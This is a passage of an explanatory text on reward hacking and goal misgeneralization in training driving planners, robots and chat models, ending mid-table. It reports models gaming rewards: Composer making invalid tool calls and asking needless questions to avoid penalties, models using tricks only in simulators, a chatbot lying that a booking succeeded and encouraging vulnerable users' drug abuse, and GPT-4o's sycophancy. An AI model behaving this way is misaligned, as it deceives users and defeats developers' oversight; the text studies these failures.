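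A higher score than the human driver's therefore may not mean better driving. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports 95.3 out of 100 on the original NAVSIM test, compared with 94.8 for the people who drove the recorded routes. The system learned its trajectories from a teacher policy with a different, hand-written reward, but the part that chooses among those trajectories was trained on the components of the benchmark score. A half-point lead is no evidence about which of two plans is better if they differ only in something the scoring formula leaves out.

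A developer can fix flaws in a score before training on it and still report results on the original. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo. The benchmark compares a plan with up to three trajectories rated by people. The standard score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan could stray between those times. It also counts only the best match, so a policy could learn to fit whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest. The training version checks the position every second from 1 to 5 and averages over the rated trajectories, with weights that depend on the ratings and not on where the car goes.

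### When the gains reverse

All the NAVSIM scores in the table come from single plans, whereas a car on the road makes a new plan several times a second. Zhu and colleagues tested the planners in a simulator, with a new plan every half second. They ran each of 288 difficult scenes in two ways. In one, a simulated controller tracked the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned. The traffic, the scoring and the planners' first plans were the same in both.

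| Planner | Tracked: before and after | Playback: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning helped all four planners when a controller tracked their plans, but it made three of them much worse under playback. After training, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

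Records of earlier playback runs show how this happened. More than four-fifths of Qwen-Drive's plans after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down. Half a second later, however, the next plan typically set a higher speed for the same moment, by an average of 2.2 metres per second, so the car kept going too fast. Tracking reduced these upward revisions to about 0.6 metres per second. When the researchers had the car follow only its first plan, the choice between tracking and playback hardly affected the score, so repeated replanning caused the problem.

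The reversal shows that the gains depend on a particular controller, which scoring one plan at a time did not reveal. It does not show that these planners would leave a real road. A real car also has a controller between the plan and the wheels, so playback is not the more realistic setting. Closed-loop training could plausibly help here, because a policy trained on the results of its own revisions would lose reward when they took the car off the road. It would still gain no reward for keeping to the correct side of the road if the score left that out.

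### Training on the road and testing on the road

A company can train a driving system with rewards from real roads, or train it in a simulator and test it on the road. Only the first method trains on real consequences, and published examples are rare. One comes from the British company Wayve, whose first demonstration, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, was a car that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits this line of work with the first successful use of deep reinforcement learning in real-world driving, for following a lane. Jaeger and colleagues cite it as an example of a simple reward, such as one for forward speed that stops when the car commits an infraction.

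Learning to drive in more demanding traffic takes millions of interactions, and a policy that is still learning would cause accidents. Developers therefore train in simulation, where errors in the simulated physics can create new loopholes. Moving the policy to a real car is also difficult. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that many simulator-trained policies rely on inputs that no real vehicle has, such as a perfect overhead map of the surrounding traffic.

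The most detailed recent comparison is *World Engine* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a driving model after it had learned from recordings. The reward combined safety, progress and comfort, with a KL penalty. The researchers varied the training data and tested the resulting policies in closed-loop simulations of rare, dangerous scenes. Success means driving for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. All three measures range from 0 to 100.

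| Data for further training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive simulation | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Interactive simulation with varied traffic | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Synthetic replays made the car safer but cut its progress by almost a third. Interactive simulation gave the best overall scores, which supports the view that practice in a closed loop improves competence. These scores can't show whether the policies gamed the reward, because the test measured much the same things as the reward.

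The researchers then applied the method to a version of Huawei's driving system and tested it on about 200 km of roads in Shanghai. The safety driver never had to intervene, while the model without the extra training needed one intervention, when it failed to yield to a merging car. That difference is too small to support a conclusion. A car that needs one intervention per 200 km on average will still complete 200 km without any about 37% of the time. Interventions are also an imperfect measure, as Knox and colleagues point out, because a cautious safety driver prevents collisions by intervening more often. The evidence from simulation is stronger. Across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%.

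In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used closed-loop training to build a steering policy for openpilot, a driver-assistance product. The policy drove in a simulator and learned to copy the action that a separate model recommended at each moment. There was no reward to game, but the policy still learned a shortcut. In one of their simulators, image flaws grew as the car strayed from the recorded path, and the policy used them as a cue for steering back. The team countered this by limiting how much information the policy could take from each image. About 500 users then drove with two versions of the policy over roughly two months, with the system engaged for around half the distance. This suggests that people found it useful, but it doesn't measure safety.

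Other companies give less detail. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes training in a learned model of traffic and says that internal road testers noticed improvements, without giving figures. *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026) explains how the robotaxi company turns one recorded encounter at a junction into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations, but it doesn't compare road results before and after the training.

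Waymo has by far the most road experience of these companies, with more than 200 million miles driven without a human driver. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), reinforcement learning takes place in a simulator, where a learned model called the Critic helps provide the feedback. Real driving affects training more slowly. The Critic flags poor driving on the road, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the new version has to pass simulated tests and a safety review before release. Events on the road therefore influence training only after the Critic has flagged them and Waymo has decided what the car should have done.

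Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic to evaluate it, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Waymo adapts the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three could miss the same problems. A separate safety system in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo also says that driving without a human exposes situations that simulation doesn't fully capture. A collision or a passenger's complaint can still reveal a fault that the Critic missed, but only after the driving model is already carrying passengers.

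## Learning the wrong goal from correct feedback

Most of the driving failures described so far came from a reward that left something out. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the policy learns to follow a cue that always accompanies the goal in training, as the blown fuse did for the pump-repair robot.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated levels with many different layouts, but in training it always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

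The agent learned in a closed loop, and its reward came from the true state of the game, with no judge or sensor in between. After it became good at finishing levels, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will sometimes touch a coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. An agent can therefore collect the coin in nearly 60% of levels without pursuing it.

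Langosco and colleagues also give a way to tell this failure from gaming. An agent that games a flawed reward scores well on that reward, but the coin agent scored badly on its own training reward once the coin had moved. A low score could also mean the agent had lost its skill, so the researchers checked whether it died or got stuck, or reached the end of the level without the coin.

Besides "run right", the wrong goal "run to the wall" also fitted the training levels, because the coin was always beside a wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the training algorithm, PPO, also trains a network to estimate future reward, and that network's estimates were highest just before the wall. The same correct reward had therefore produced one error in the agent's actions and a different one in its reward estimates.

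### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and moving it more often helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere.

A rough calculation shows why even a few such levels matter. Suppose that an agent always survives, that running right collects a moved coin by accident with probability b = 0.55, and that the coin has moved in a share p of the training levels. Running right then earns an average of

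10 · (1 − p + p · b)

points per level, while pursuing the coin earns 10. With p = 0.02, running right earns 9.91. That is a small disadvantage, but training can act on it. With p = 0, both policies earn exactly 10, and neither longer training nor more accurate measurement of the coin would separate them.

The right features have to vary. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to get through new levels but not what to look for in them. How much variation is needed depends on the task. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, a mouse learned to run there. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

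Sometimes the training situations fit more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A developer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have had to include lines of other colours in training.

In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

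If the levels that separate the cue from the goal are very rare, they hardly affect the average reward, and the policy may not learn from them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimizing the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and what the policy earns. In the coin calculation, running right has an average regret of 4.5 points on levels with a moved coin, however rare those levels are. The paper proves that approximately maximizing the average reward can produce a wrong goal, while approximately minimizing the worst-case regret cannot. In its experiments, ordinary domain randomization led to wrong goals. Methods that select training levels by regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. These methods can select only levels that the generator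 can produce.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Closed-loop training has a clearer advantage over plain imitation, in which a policy learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings. The recordings contain only situations that the expert reached. If a driving policy drifts a metre to the left, the resulting view may not appear in any of them, so the policy is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

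Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Suppose the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action at each step in the expert's situations, a task lasts T steps, and no step can cost more than 1. A mistake at any of the T steps can spoil up to T steps, so the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

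T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100, which means that the policy could fail at every step.

That is the worst case, but large losses occur in quite simple problems. In one example the paper cites, a policy predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. It receives the correct previous item during training but has to use its own prediction afterwards. With the same values of T and ε, it makes about 29 mistakes on average, but would make only one if it kept receiving the correct items.

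Now suppose that ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. The bound becomes

uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, the bound is 1 instead of 100. DAgger aims for a low error rate of this kind. After each round of driving, it adds the teacher's new labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy on the whole set.

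The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If an expert could steer a drifting car back within a few steps, u is small. If nobody could correct a wrong action, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, although the situations a policy reaches on its own may be harder for it than the expert's.

Compounding errors are failures of skill and don't involve a reward. But practice in the situations that a policy's own actions lead to can also correct the policy if it has learned to rely on the wrong cue.

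### Braking because the brake light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light is on in most of the images in which the driver is braking. A policy can therefore predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. When that policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no reason to start. A policy that never sees the dashboard has to look at the road instead, and it drives better with less information. This is called causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause.

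A policy's own past motion can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking once every 50 video frames. A policy that always repeats the previous action would match the driver 98% of the time, but on the road it would never start to brake. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

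De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with two policies that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one received the car's past positions as an input. That policy predicted new recordings better, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better), so a developer who tested only on recordings would have chosen it. When the policies drove, however, it averaged 6.49 collisions and the other averaged 3.38, though both figures varied widely.

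Running the policy can reveal which inputs to ignore. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and recorded only the total reward of each run. They tested this on two simple control tasks, adding the previous action as a misleading input, and identified the right inputs within tens of runs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes the state in which a run begins and needs no reward or further help from the expert.

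The coin agent also practised in a closed loop, but that did not help because nothing it did could move the coin. The car's actions, by contrast, can expose its mistake. If it brakes only when the light is on, it will arrive at a pedestrian with the light off, a combination that the recordings rarely contain, and a reward or a teacher can then correct it.

### Adding rewards to imitation in driving

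Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco to compare four ways of training a driving policy. The first was plain imitation. In the second, closed-loop imitation, the policy drove in a simulator and learned to make its drives resemble human ones. The third used only a reward that penalized getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. The fourth combined this reward with imitation.

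A failure is a collision or a departure from the road during a scene of about ten seconds. Route progress is the distance the policy covers as a share of the distance the human driver covered. The figures are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
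| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, closed-loop imitation failed 27% less often than plain imitation, although it had no reward for safety. Results varied by almost a percentage point between training runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. On ordinary scenes it failed slightly more often, and it covered less of the route.

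The reward left out progress and traffic rules, so it had the same kind of gap as other driving rewards. In a small sample of 40 failures from each policy, 7 of the combined policy's failures began when it strayed into another lane, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. Another 15 of the combined policy's failures occurred because the surrounding traffic only replayed its recorded movements and ran into a car that was no longer where the human driver had been.

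Combining imitation with reinforcement learning has since become common, as in *World Engine* and several of the NAVSIM planners. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) used almost the same penalties as Waymo and added rewards for smoothness, progress and reaching the destination. They also built a test for copying. Their planner sees one second of past motion, which in ordinary recordings largely determines where the car goes next. They created 9,096 scenarios from 3,888 recorded scenes by giving the car new destinations, such as one on the left when the driver had gone straight.

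The first tests compared three ways of running a single planner, trained by imitation, on the original scenes with traffic that reacted to the car. When the car followed one plan to the end, it reached its destination in 37.9% of scenes. When it made new plans as it drove, it succeeded in only 15.4%, because successive plans were unstable. Adding a controller that turned the plans into feasible steering and acceleration raised this to 51.3%. The planner's training was the same in all three cases, so these figures do not measure the effect of closed-loop training.

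The scenarios with new destinations provide that comparison.

| Training | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Both | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The combined policy almost never got stuck, but more than half of the cars that would otherwise have been stuck collided or went off the road. Practice may not explain all of the gain in arrivals, because the combined policy received the destination as an input, whereas the imitation planner proposed six paths and the researchers picked the one that ended nearest to the destination. Reinforcement learning may have reduced copying here, but it did not make the driving safer.

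### Robots that repeat a familiar task

The robot arm trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer because a flawed judge rewarded it for doing so. Robots can also choose the wrong object after training on correct demonstrations. In simulation, Xing, Luo and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025) told three general-purpose policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can. The policies had learned from more than a million recordings, in which spoons and towels came from one set and Coke cans from another. Each set had its own tasks and surroundings, so a policy could infer the task from the look of the scene without using the instruction.

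The researchers reproduced the problem on a real robot arm. They showed the policy π0 one task from one camera position and a second task from another. When they swapped the camera positions, π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials and often did the task it had been shown from that position. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75%, and π0 no longer chose its task by camera position.

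More variety can also make generalization worse. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations fell to zero because the camera position now identified the task exactly. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that more data helps "only when it introduces the relevant variation".

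*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined how such policies fail. The researchers changed the objects, positions or instructions in simulated tasks and labelled 381 attempts by a newer policy, π0.5. The robot carried out a task it had already learned, or a mixture of two, in 69% of the attempts, and its behaviour became incoherent in only 4%. In nine trials, the researchers swapped object positions and added a further shift. Each time the arm adjusted to the shift but reached for the wrong object, so the policy was using the camera to guide the movement but not to choose the target.

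They then compared two ways to use 400 demonstrations on a real robot arm. One policy trained on a single layout, and the other on four layouts in which the same instruction called for different movements. In 40 trials with positions that were new to both policies, the first succeeded 3 times and the second 30 times. Training on matched pairs of layouts in the same update raised the second policy's successes to 35.

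The robots learned only the distinctions that the demonstrations contained. In one set of simulated tasks, training on varied layouts made the policy respond to a new destination, reducing the number of trials in which it wrongly completed the original placement from 29 of 30 to 3. But every instruction in that set was about a bowl, so the policy still picked up the bowl when the instruction named something else.

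The differences also have to be visible. When the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, the required movement changed but the images looked much the same, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead train the policy to predict features of the future that do not depend on the surroundings. This reduced the policy's reliance on shortcuts, and it succeeded in 69.1% of trials in a test with altered scenes, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

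### What practice can vary

All of these robots learned by imitation, so they might have done better if they had practised. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenVLA, a robot policy built on the language model Llama-2-7B. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it in a container. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations, and adding more did not improve it. The other practised using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and earned a reward for holding the correct object and a larger reward for putting it in the container. Both versions trained with varied tables, objects and object positions.

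The two policies did about equally well under the training conditions, but the one that had practised did 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. In a wider set of tests, its advantage was largest when the arm or the objects started in new positions, or when an object moved during the attempt. The advantage was smaller for new objects and instructions, and there was none for new textures and backgrounds.

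We would expect this pattern if interaction helps where it produces situations that separate the cue from the goal. A robot that practises will miss objects, drop them and end up in awkward positions, so it has to learn from the object's actual position. But practice cannot change the table's surface, and Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those in its training. Their experiment covered one kind of task in simulation. But Chen and colleagues also report that much of the advantage of varied layouts remained after reinforcement learning, which suggests that practice did not fully replace the missing demonstrations.

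The same limit applies to a chat model that learns from consequences. Suppose a model writes repair instructions, a technician carries them out, and the reward depends on whether the pump runs for the next month. Suppose every customer in training has diagnosed the fault correctly. Agreeing with the customer then earns the same full reward as working out the fault. Exploration would strengthen the habit of agreeing, because the pump would stay broken whenever the model tried a different diagnosis. After training, a customer who wrongly blames the inlet valve may receive instructions for replacing it. To prevent this, the developers would need to include customers who are sometimes wrong in the training.

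## Training on the reactions of live users

If a model is rewarded when a pump runs, its wording can't change the reward. Companies seldom have sensors in customers' homes to measure such results, so some train on what users do next, such as keeping a suggestion, clicking a thumbs-up or complaining. The users are in effect the environment, and their reactions are real consequences of the model's output. But users read what the model writes, so its wording can affect the reward. For example, a customer who is told that a rattling motor is normal may thank the model before the motor burns out.

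### A click as the reward

The company Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turned these responses into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

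0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor released new versions throughout the day and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to collect the data for each update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer.

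A programmer usually accepts or rejects a suggestion before running the code. Under the simplified reward, a closing bracket that users accept 90% of the time earns 0.65 on average, while a useful function that they accept 40% of the time earns only 0.15. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the suggestion's size. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with its Copilot assistant. The company had optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also reports how many of the accepted characters users keep.

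### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer model does longer programming jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), written by Cursor employees, describes how the company trains the model on production use. The figures are the company's own.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version for regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version. The whole process takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say they use real people because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

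In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether these are relative changes. According to Daily Dose of DS, an online course, the rewards in this training included kept edits and dissatisfied messages. If so, two of these measures were also used to train the model, so the comparison can't rule out gaming.

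Live training comes only after extensive simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer's research lead, Federico Cassano, explains that a model has to be good already, or nobody will use it and provide feedback. In a simulator, developers can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A real request yields one attempt, and if it goes badly, a real user suffers. Live training does have a clear advantage, because tricks that work only in a simulator earn no reward. Cassano reports that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use in production.

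### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer has to call tools to read files or run terminal commands. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. The discarded examples could not have reinforced these calls directly, so the penalties probably made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely, and some of that probability shifted to invalid calls, which were not penalized.

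The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. They don't say how they noticed the problem. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also added written feedback on individual mistakes, such as a bad tool call. A single reward for a long session can show that something went wrong but gives little information about where.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good then averages −0.2, so asking a question earns a higher reward even when the request is clear and the work is just hard. The Tab reward creates a similar incentive to hold back, but Cursor intended it.

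Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, but they haven't published the new function. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each question would give an edit a higher expected reward than a question whenever the edit's chance of being good exceeded 35%. This penalty would also discourage some necessary questions, so someone has to decide how often Composer should ask.

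### Do users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more to exploit but makes cheating harder to sustain. Every stage can contain a loophole, from collecting the data to calculating the reward. But while a model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, users who are trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack shows developers a flaw in the training setup.

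The two Composer cases support the first half of this argument better than the second. One loophole was in the selection of data and the other in the reward function. The engineers could see the editing rate fall in users' sessions, and users' reactions presumably helped to penalize bad edits. But those penalties also meant that the model could get a higher reward by avoiding edits. Complaints about needless questions may have lowered the reward, but not enough to stop the model from asking them. The engineers decided to monitor the editing rate, worked out why it was falling and rewrote the reward. Without that change, further updates would have kept reinforcing the questions.

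Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That is correct, but it would also be true of a simulator whose tests captured what users want.

Users' reactions also influence Composer through a slower process, which Cursor's Lee Robinson describes in a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). Cursor classifies the weaknesses that users' ratings and comments reveal, and its engineers report problems from their daily work. The company uses this information to create new evaluations and harder training tasks, and to adjust the rewards, so it can act on complaints about things the current reward doesn't measure.

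### Hearts for saying goodbye

A test at Meta shows that live users can fail to expose a hack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which users do for about 0.1% of messages. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

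| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The version with the highest weight on hearts began to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in consecutive replies. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Meta's reward encouraged too few questions, the opposite of the problem with Composer's reward.

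The version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts. Much of its gain may have come from a more cheerful tone, so users didn't necessarily like the farewells. But anyone who looked only at the rate of hearts would have chosen this version. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies and limited it by testing different weights and preferring the lower one. They had trained the chatbot on predicted reactions, whereas Cursor keeps collecting new ones. With new reactions, repeated farewells might have stopped getting hearts.

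A live test can favour the worse of two models because users bring harder requests to the better one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a theoretical example with two models that draft emails. Both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the better model's drafts are more often excellent. Users who receive an excellent draft try a difficult request next, and the better model succeeds at 70% of those and the other at 30%.

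If each model starts with 100 users, the better model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult requests in the second round and succeeds at 72% of them. The worse model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests and succeeds at 83%. The better model scores lower in the live comparison even though it does at least as well on both kinds of request. A policy trained on the success rate could raise its score by steering users towards routine requests. Testing both models on the same requests would avoid the problem.

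### Manipulating one user in fifty

Some users may reward a model for harming them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

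In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by the background information in its prompt, which described the 2% as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, though the result did not depend on this wording.

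The other 98% of users offered no protection because the model could treat vulnerable users differently. Suppose sound advice gets a reward of 1 from ordinary users and 0 from vulnerable ones, and encouragement gets the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.98, while giving ordinary users sound advice and vulnerable users encouragement averages 1. Ordinary users never see the harmful replies, so they can't penalize them. Paid raters are harder to target, as Williams and colleagues point out, because the model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. In this respect, training on live users offers more opportunity for gaming than ordinary RLHF does.

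The researchers tried two safeguards. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

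Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. They reproduced the main result with models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The experiments therefore show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people consulted GPT-4o advisers that had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This suggests that ratings would do little to discourage manipulation, but it doesn't show that training leads to manipulation, because the researchers had given the advisers their objective. Users can also manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that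 a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information to everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and pushed them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings, like the preference data used in RLHF, sometimes favour agreeable answers.

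The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its statement doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually. A simple example shows how two additions can be harmless separately but not together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while each of two new signals scores it 0.8 higher. If developers add one new signal and give it a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer still wins:

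0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.175.

If they add both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer wins:

0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.15.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the update.

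The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear to OpenAI from its monitoring of early use, including user feedback. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over concerns about behaviour even if live tests looked good.

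This episode partly supports Cursor's claim, since wide use helped reveal the problem within days. But users' reactions had also contributed to the reward and led OpenAI to release the update. Staff corrected the problem by judging the model's behaviour against the company's own principles and withdrawing the update. More training on the same ratings might have made the model even more agreeable.

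### From a click to code that lasts

Some reactions are harder for a model to influence than others. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. The first, the Keep Rate, is the share of an agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied, from signs such as whether they move on to the next feature or paste in an error report.

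| Signal | When it arrives | How a model could raise it without doing better work |
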